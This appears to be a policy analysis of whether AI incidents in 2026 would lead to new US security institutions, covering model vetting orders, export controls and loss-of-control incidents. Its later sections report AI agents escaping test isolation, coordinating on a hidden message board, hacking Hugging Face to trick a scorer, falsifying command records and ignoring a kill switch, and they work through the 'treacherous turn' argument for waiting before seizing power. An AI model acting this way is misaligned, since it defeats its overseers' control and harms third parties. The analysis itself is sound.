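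Foreign interference had also become a partisan accusation by 2026. In July, President Trump claimed in a televised address that China had tried to influence the 2020 election. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) reports that the actions he cited were legal purchases of voter rolls. Democrats on the intelligence committees prepared for him to allege interference in the midterms too, according to CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (2026). Officials in 2016 had feared that a true warning would look partisan, and ten years later each party had reason to distrust a warning from the other.

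### How an influence operation scores

The last column supposes a large AI operation that many people believe changed the result of an American election.

| Feature | United States, 2016 | Romania, 2024 | United States, 2026 | Large AI operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Visible | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Foreign adversary blamed | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
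| Measurable gap | No | No | No | No |
| Public fear | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

No influence operation rates above "partly" for visibility, because people see the messages but not who sent them. The large operation rates only "partly" for blame, because the government that would have to accuse a foreign state might owe its election victory to that state. Fear would probably divide along party lines. On these features, an influence operation is a weaker candidate trigger for reorganization than a deadly attack, and slightly weaker than a theft that becomes public.

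An operation that helped neither party might be more likely to trigger a reorganization. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the existing law on automated calls covered AI voices. The commission could act quickly because no party defended the calls, but also because it could use an existing law and didn't need a new body. To trigger a reorganization, a comparable foreign operation would have to do much more damage, perhaps by keeping so many people in both parties from voting that a state had to rerun its election.

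## The view that a dangerous capability shown at home is enough

An American company may discover that its own model has a dangerous skill before anyone uses it to do harm. Officials then don't have to identify a foreign culprit or argue about damage, as they did in a way that weakened the response to Russian interference. This happened in 2026 with models that find flaws in software. The administration forced one company's newest models off the market three days after launch, but by early December it had built little that seemed likely to last.

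### Why officials might act before any harm

A government can deal with a domestic company more easily than with a foreign attacker, because it knows who made the model and can tell the company to stop. A skill such as breaking into networks also has an obvious military use. The National Security Agency breaks into networks itself, so it can check a developer's claims without waiting for an attack.

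Mahmood (2026) made this case in May in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He pointed out that AI systems had found thousands of vulnerabilities in infrastructure that people had thought secure, and that companies were keeping their best models from the public. "These product releases are now national security events," he wrote. He wanted the government to act early because capabilities spread. By his figures, open-weight models catch up with the frontier in three months on average, and after that neither developers nor governments can limit their use. Epoch AI estimates four months. A government that waited for an attack could miss the only period in which defenders have the better tools.

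The argument carries more weight because Mahmood rejects what he calls "safetyism" and "doomerism", and his institute supports an administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone. But he asked for a national strategy, more experts in government and lead agencies to test models, rather than a new agency. In Kingdon's terms, the solution in the policy stream was to give existing bodies more work.

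### Mythos Preview and the vetting order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences before wider release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic warned that malicious hackers could use the model's skill at finding software flaws against critical networks. Officials grew increasingly concerned after the warning, according to the Associated Press story *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (CityNews, 2026). A company that holds back a product gives up sales, which makes its warning more believable than ordinary publicity, although scarcity can also be good marketing.

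President Trump hesitated. In May he postponed a ceremony to sign an order on AI because he worried that it could dull America's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The draft had given the government 90 days with a new model, and Tom's Hardware reports that the final version cut this to 30. He signed it on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

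1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber skills, and the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can volunteer such a model for government examination for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the other trusted partners, not before public release as news reports usually say, so the public might wait longer. If Mahmood is right about open-weight models, a full 30-day review would use up about a third of a three-month head start before a hospital or a bank could use the model to find flaws in its own systems.

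The order rules out any mandatory licence for AI models. It provides no new money, so agencies must work within their existing budgets and look for unused grant funds. But it requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse where government and industry work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

Mythos Preview probably caused the order, or at least sped it up. The evidence is the administration's change of policy, which is nearly as informative as a stalled proposal would have been. In May 2025 the same administration had announced the end of a Biden-era rule that put export controls on model weights. A year later it wanted to examine models before their release, and it chose to test them for the skill that Anthropic had warned about.

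### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June as its most powerful public model. Safeguards distinguished it from Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not offer to the general public. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter barring foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models.

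The two sides agree on little except that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, gave the administration's account the next day. He said that officials had told Anthropic about the problem and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the government had then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware). Sacks considered the problem serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable.

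Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) presents the problem as minor. It says the company had seen only a narrow method that revealed a few simple, already known flaws, which other public models could find without such a method. It adds that applying this standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted Congress to define it in a law with a fair and transparent process.

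The accounts of that Friday also differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also quotes a source at Anthropic, who said the company received a call at one o'clock, was given 90 minutes to take the models down, and got no details of the threat. Both accounts could be true if officials demanded a withdrawal without sharing their evidence.

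Outsiders could not check how serious the problem was, because the government did not publish its evidence and Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its product. If other models could do the same, the order did little to stop attackers. It might still have been a sensible way to show developers that the government expected them to cooperate.

Officials were worried about more than one company, although they gave Anthropic an order and made only a request of OpenAI. On 26 June, two weeks after the order, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would at first release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the government had approved. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the limits lasted about two weeks. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (Just Security, 2026) notes that it was unclear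 why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" in February and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, but a grudge does not explain the request to Anthropic's chief rival.

On the same day as OpenAI's announcement, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of American firms and agencies. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Lutnick also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 became available to everyone again, but Mythos 5 went only to American organizations that the government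 had approved, so officials kept some say over who could use it after the legal order ended. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

### Whether access to a model is an export

Export law let the government act quickly, but it is doubtful that the law covers this use. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence for some kind of transaction. The Commerce Department can send one without the public consultation that new regulations normally require. It had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

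Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* contains the most detailed objections. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it covered foreigners from every country. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", but only when the company releases technology or source code. People who use Fable 5 send questions and receive answers without ever seeing the weights. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

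The government could reply that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a rival can distil the model from its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the department does not count sharing that version with a foreigner as a deemed export.

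Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and finds its authority plausible. Weights are clearly technology, and he suggests that some of a model's answers might be too, if they help someone build hacking tools. But a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including researchers who might be needed to fix the problem. He also doubts that remote use is an export. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use by foreigners, and the bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such use.

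The order therefore probably went beyond the law as it applied to ordinary users. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised the more practical objection that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a port where inspectors can check serial numbers. This objection applies poorly to Fable 5, because Anthropic runs the model itself and shut it off by midnight. It is much stronger for open-weight models.

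### What remained by December

| Measure | Date | Basis | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary vetting framework | Finished by 1 August | Executive order | In place, but still unpublished on 10 September |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | Letter to one company | Lifted on 30 June |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | Request to one company | Ended after about two weeks |
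| Safety accord with AI companies | Late September | Voluntary promises | Internal teams and outside auditors due by the end of 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | Presidential decision | Report due around the start of February 2027 |

The vetting framework is the most likely to last, because it gives the NSA a continuing job, but it is hard to judge from outside. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that officials met their deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would begin to use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that this had not changed in September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert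 can catch a mistake. It also criticizes the lack of public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has prominent members but no clear powers of its own. Its members include Vice President Vance and Hegseth, and it has 120 days to report to the president, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Democrats such as Representative Lori Trahan complained that Congress had not authorized it. The task force is weak evidence that a demonstrated capability is enough, because MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) links its work to several incidents that summer in which models acted without authorization, a different kind of event from a demonstrated capability.

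The force met AI companies in early December. An independent committee will judge whether the companies are keeping their promises, and they planned for it to meet by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)). The companies will create the internal teams and hire the auditors themselves, so these arrangements add no government staff.

There is little public sign of new funding either. Two bills would have gone further, one by requiring independent audits and security testing of frontier models, and the other by making the Commerce Department notify Congress of serious AI incidents. Neither appears to have become law by early December.

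Most of this is a second-level response. The NSA's new job comes close to the third level, but the agency cannot compel a company to take part, and a later president could cancel the order. The export controls were much more forceful. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) treats them as a claim to a new power. They would count as a third-level response if the department kept using them, but so far it has used them on one company for 18 days.

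The government's ability to act so quickly may be the main reason so little followed. De Mooy thinks developers complied because they judged that resisting would be worse for them, and she worries that White House discretion could become a permanent system without any law. If a phone call is enough to delay a model, the president has little reason to ask Congress for an agency. Companies would prefer clear rules, but they cannot pass laws. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was in talks with the government about a framework for future cases.

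### The atomic bomb and the Act of 1946

The atomic bomb is the best example of a capability that did lead to a new institution. The United States tested the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima with another on 6 August. That day, President Truman said he would ask Congress to consider a commission to control atomic power within the United States. He signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. On 1 January 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members, took over the laboratories and factories that the Army had run during the war. This was a fourth-level response well within two years.

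The act went much further than anything the government has tried with AI. It gave the commission ownership of all material that could be used to make a bomb, and it made information about the design of atomic weapons secret by default, no matter who had discovered it. An equivalent law for AI would give the government ownership of the weights of the most capable models and restrict what researchers could publish about building them.

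The atomic bomb is a weaker precedent than it first appears. Americans learned of it from its use in war, not from a harmless demonstration. The Army explained the New Mexico test as an accident at an ammunition store, and the public heard the truth only after the bomb had killed tens of thousands of people in Japan. A committee of officials and scientists had also been working on postwar control since May 1945, so a draft law was nearly ready when the war ended. The War Department's bill reached Congress that October, and most of the delay after that came from a fight over how much control to give the military.

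Ownership is probably the most important difference. The government had paid for the bomb and owned the factories, so Congress had to decide who would control them next but did not have to take them from anyone. Private companies own the frontier models, employ the people who understand them and can afford to lobby against a takeover. Congress can also leave the models where they are, which was hardly an option for the bomb.

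### How a domestic capability scores

| Feature | Atomic bomb, 1945 | Mythos Preview and Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Yes |
| Visible | Yes | Partly |
| Foreign adversary blamed | No | No |
| Measurable gap | No | No |
| Public fear | Partly | Partly at most |

A model launch is sudden, but people cannot easily see what makes the model dangerous, especially if the developer withholds the most capable version. The vetting order could make future capabilities even less visible, because officials would see them first in classified tests. Neither the bomb nor the models put the United States behind a rival. The bomb rates only "partly" on fear because people were relieved that the war had ended but also worried that other countries would build their own bombs.

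The two cases score almost the same, although one produced a powerful commission and the other mostly temporary measures. Visible destruction explains some of the difference, but who owned the technology probably explains more. Demonstrating a capability therefore often leads officials to act, but much less reliably leads them to reorganize. That could change if a court ruled that access to a model is not an export. The president would then lose his quickest way of stopping a release. Unless companies kept agreeing to his requests, he would have to ask Congress for a new power and for someone to use it.

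## The view that an AI system escaping control would do it

The main reason to expect a loss-of-control incident to trigger a reorganization is that it would give officials a specific event to respond to, such as an AI system breaking into a company's network without a person telling it to. When officials restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, by contrast, they were worried about what someone might do with it. Governments find it hard to act against a danger that exists only in arguments and laboratory tests, because anyone who objects to the burden can reply that it has never happened. After an incident, people who want new rules are only asking the government to stop it from happening again.

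Existing institutions would also be badly suited to the problem. Cyber agencies look for hostile hackers, and criminal courts look for criminal intent. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor, told senators in September 2026 that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws when the hacker is an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own). The company responsible could not easily ask the government to let company staff fix the problem, because it would have just lost control of its own machines.

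Several incidents of this kind became public in 2026 and give some evidence of how governments react. By early December, none had led to a new permanent body or a transfer of powers.

### Whether there would be a warning

According to an older argument, this kind of event would probably never happen. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn": a system clever enough to seize power would also be clever enough to behave well until it was likely to succeed. Only systems within a narrow range of ability could then frighten people and still fail, and even those would have good reason to wait.

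Suppose such a system would succeed with probability a if it tried now and a higher probability b if it tried later, and that it could not try again after failing. Let q be the probability that it still exists later with the same aims. Waiting is better whenever q × b is greater than a. If a is 1% and b is 50%, the system should wait unless q is below 2%. Developers replace their models every few months, which lowers q, but perhaps not to below 2%.

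A better reply is that current systems don't seem to make such long plans. Their skills are also uneven, so a system may be expert at breaking into networks but poor at judging what will happen next. Such systems fail clumsily and in public, and they can frighten people without coming close to seizing power. The agents in the largest incident of 2026 had nothing to gain by waiting, because they were trying to pass a test and a better score was useful only while the test was running.

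### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It meant to keep each agent isolated from the internet and from the other agents, but it ran the test without all the safeguards it uses for public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the following dates:

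- **12 May:** During training, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store. Two weeks later an agent used the store to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next problem did not know what it meant.
- **4–8 July:** The agents' activity crashed the store. Security staff rebuilt it, which wiped out the agents' message board by accident, and the agents soon made another.
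- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the attack. It said an autonomous AI agent system had driven it "end to end", as Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, reports, but the public did not yet know whose system it was.
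- **19 July:** An alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity. Agents had by then gained full control of one of the company's own research clusters.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. It told the public the next day.

Nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI thus realized that its own models were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company found out when it asked for credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been.

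METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

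The agents' most common motive for attacking Hugging Face, according to their written reasoning, was to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Early reports, including one in Fortune (2026), said they were looking for the test's answers, though METR found that they had little need to steal any. Within four hours they had worked out a cheat that produced the correct answer to any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would fail anyone who had obviously cheated. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had found the answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

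The agents also rarely gave up. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. But some agents refused to take part in the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical".

One of METR's findings gives Bostrom's argument some support. More than 7% of the transcripts it studied contained false records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. These attempts were easy to notice and mainly aimed at the automatic scorer, since agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. Agents that put the same effort into fooling human investigators might leave much less evidence. Detection may already be falling behind, as Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*. Future incidents could therefore be more serious and less visible.

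The investigation covered only one week, although the agents had used message boards since May and continued to attack OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's safeguards and the extent of the damage. METR took no payment for the work. It has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and says these could take weeks or months (The Decoder).

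OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) uses the same term. The term is reasonable if a warning shot only has to make a larger danger believable. Some people in AI safety have suggested a stricter test, under which the event must change the minds of more than half of those who had dismissed the danger. There is no good evidence that the breach did that.

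### Other incidents

The breach was the largest of many incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from the previous peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The increase is small, and greater press attention after July could explain it. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists several better-known cases, and AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account, describes the October case.

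| Developer of the model | When | What the system did | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2026 | Got into three real companies' systems by guessing passwords and using exposed ones | Tribune Online |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | Accessed an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme | Tribune Online |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Invented an anonymous tip about a homicide and sent it to the Philadelphia police | Tribune Online |
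| Anthropic | Disclosed July to September 2026 | In four separate tests, reached real systems; one model deleted a business's records and another published malicious software | Hindustan Times |
| Google, according to the researchers running the test | 20 October 2026 | About 40 agents searched Epoch AI's website for administrators' passwords and confidential test results | AndreyEx |
| OpenAI | Disclosed 18 November 2026 | Wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an outsider, but never ran them | Hindustan Times |

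Several of these are weaker evidence of AI escaping control than the Hugging Face breach. The Google model in May and the Anthropic models had internet access because their tests were badly configured, whereas OpenAI's agents had to defeat the barriers around them. In October the research company Trajectory Labs gave its agents an impossible task and told them never to stop or give up. Even so, when the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognized the copy and found their way back to the real site. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

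### What governments and companies did

Most official responses were at the first level. The White House was monitoring the breach by 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). That day, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. In September, Finland and Norway called for international standards and compulsory testing before release. On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican, held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, and an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. At the second level, the White House task force of October was partly a response to the summer's incidents.

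The companies acted faster than the government. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Press Trust of India linked the broader pause to an agent that evaded internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed American government websites.

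Some of these responses would probably have happened without the breach. The FTC inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role, according to Axios, so the breach cannot have caused it. At Hawley's hearing, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, promoted a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. He and Hawley had introduced it in September 2025, ten months before the breach. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on the oversight of frontier models, grew out of a draft from June. Both bills began before the breach, which again fits Kingdon's account.

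The breach clearly helped cause OpenAI's first pause, because the company cites both the breach and the abilities of its next model as reasons. The breach also seems to have prompted the Kill Switch Act, which appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure. But the act might not have applied to the breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Most of the agents in July ran on an unreleased model during a test. Lieu and Moran may have started from an older draft or written the bill before the details were public.

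### Legislation from October to December

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in mid-September, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that Congress had essentially lost its chance to pass anything before the midterm elections, but several proposals appeared anyway.

The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down one of its most powerful systems. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would make developers and operators liable under civil and criminal law when agents hack someone (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

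Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. The draft would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, but only with a judge's approval (The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). It lists loss of control among the dangers. Only the Commerce Department could stop a release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Anthropic had been promoting these ideas since June, so the draft is poor evidence of the breach's influence.

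Depending on the proposal, the main role would go to the Department of Homeland Security, Energy or Commerce. Zegart's account of the 1940s suggests that each department might defend its claim to that role. All three already exist, so giving them new duties would be a third-level response and would not by itself be a rapid reorganization.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their leadership in November, wanted his bill passed before the end of the year, but it was still in committee. Democrats had won at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a presidential veto. This could matter because President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry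 (WPXI, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*). Still, the law firm Crowell & Moring sees enough interest in both parties for some bills to pass (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Congress was having trouble even reorganizing itself. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat expected to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

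### What the incidents lacked

No deaths from these incidents are publicly known, and no incident stopped a service that many people rely on. OpenAI said the July breach did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products. The Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 did much more visible harm, but it led only to new rules for existing agencies.

There was no foreign culprit either, and the victim of the largest incident was another AI company. At Hawley's hearing, two Republican senators responded to the attacks by American systems with warnings against falling behind China. The incidents thus gave some politicians no reason to drop that concern, which is their main objection to regulation.

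People also disagreed about whether to blame the AI or its operators. OpenAI wrote that its agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed". Cris Thomas, a security specialist, answered that "the AI didn’t rent the servers, design the experiment, lower the guardrails" (Muncaster 2026, *OpenAI*). According to Hendrix, many observers had already seen OpenAI's first statement as an attempt to shift the blame to its AI.

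OpenAI's own findings mostly support Thomas. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes that the company failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In later tests, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. But operators were only part of the cause, because OpenAI also found that training had unintentionally rewarded the unreleased model for increasingly elaborate cheating.

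The remedy depends on which side of this dispute is right. If careless operators were to blame, courts and the FTC could punish them under existing law, perhaps with clearer rules on liability. Hawley takes this view, and told the hearing that AI agents are "a product" and that whoever makes one recklessly should be responsible for the damage. If such systems can escape careful operators too, suing a company afterwards would not be enough, and the case for a permanent body to inspect laboratories and stop dangerous experiments would be stronger. The July breach does not settle whether they can, because the operators had not been careful.

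### What a worse incident would add

Harm to the public is the most obvious addition. Hawley's examples were a crashed hospital emergency room and a bank whose customers could not get their money. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that similar events could easily occur in financial markets. Anthropic's draft sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, which is a convenient measure of a serious incident. No event in 2026 is publicly known to have come close to it.

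A worse incident might also last longer. The attack on Hugging Face took about two and a half days, and OpenAI could stop its agents by ending the test. Dario Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, according to IBTimes UK. Amodei heads a company that sells AI and wants particular rules for it, and many experts might think his timeline is too short. But even a much smaller botnet could still be running when Congress met to discuss it. No single company could shut it down, so the government would have to decide who was in charge of the response.

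Finally, the agents might defeat safeguards that were working properly. That would be stronger evidence than a higher damage bill that careful operators are not enough. One hint that this could happen is a Tom's Hardware report that an OpenAI agent bypassed several fail-safes and did not respond to a "kill switch", so someone had to stop it by hand. An escape by an open-weight model would be even harder to stop, because an order to the developer would have no effect. OpenAI expects open-weight models to match its agents' hacking abilities soon.

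An incident with all three additions would probably lead Congress to pass one of the pending bills, because it would already have a draft to work from. A new permanent body is less certain, because Congress could expand CISA and the FBI instead. Congress would be most likely to create a new body after an incident in which these agencies visibly tried and failed to stop an AI system.

### How loss of control scores

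The last column supposes an incident that injures many people or interrupts an essential service for days.

| Feature | Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Yes |
| Visible | Partly | Yes |
| Foreign adversary blamed | No | No |
| Measurable gap | No | No |
| Public fear | Partly | Yes |

The public heard about the breach quickly but depended on OpenAI for most of the evidence, so the breach was only partly visible. The scores for a severe incident assume an American system. A Chinese system that escaped and did damage in the United States would give politicians a foreign country to blame, even if nobody in China had intended the damage.

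A severe incident would match 9/11 on every feature except that no foreign actor would be blamed. None of the five past shocks had that combination. COVID-19 is the closest, but it was not sudden, so the response to it is weak evidence of how fast Congress would act after a sudden disaster with an American company at its centre.

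## The view that no single event is enough or needed

The incidents of 2026 alarmed Washington, but by early December none had led to a new permanent security body. The right event may not have happened yet, or it may be a mistake to look for one. A shock may not be enough, because a government can use one only if it already has plans, experts and political support. A shock may also be unnecessary, if leaders can recognize a danger without living through a disaster. Either claim could be true without the other.

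### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the ozone hole

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failures and operators' mistakes. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. Foreign governments studied the accident, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, strengthened its voluntary safety programmes, but no treaty followed.

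A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Fallout crossed Europe, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation. Within five months, governments negotiated two binding conventions through the IAEA, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on assistance afterwards.

Action to protect the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, came more slowly. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the layer, and for a decade the chemical industry held off regulation. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases. By then the UN Environment Programme had a negotiating framework, and DuPont, a leading producer, expected to profit from substitutes.

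These cases suggest five conditions under which a shock leads to an international agreement: an existing institution that can bring governments together, a clearly identified cause, harm that crosses borders, political alignment, and an available solution. The scores below are judgements.

| Shock | Existing institution | Clear attribution | Harm across borders | Political alignment | Available solution | Binding agreement |
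|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | None |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions, 1986 |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | Pandemic Agreement, 2025, without the United States or any means of enforcement |

Other cases suggest that severity matters less than one might expect. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. The 2003 SARS epidemic led governments to strengthen existing health rules, and the 2014 Ebola outbreak led mainly to calls for better preparation. Still, the conditions come from very few cases and tend to occur together, so it is hard to say which matter.

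They also explain treaties rather than security agencies. Congress can create an agency without any foreign partner, so it can act even when the harm stays within the country. Three Mile Island led to much more change in the United States than abroad. In December 1979 the nuclear industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. That month President Carter also moved the lead role in planning for emergencies around nuclear plants from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). If FEMA counts as a security body, which is arguable, this was a lasting transfer of powers to one within nine months of the accident. Carter had proposed FEMA the year before, so although it opened four days after the accident, the accident only added to its duties.

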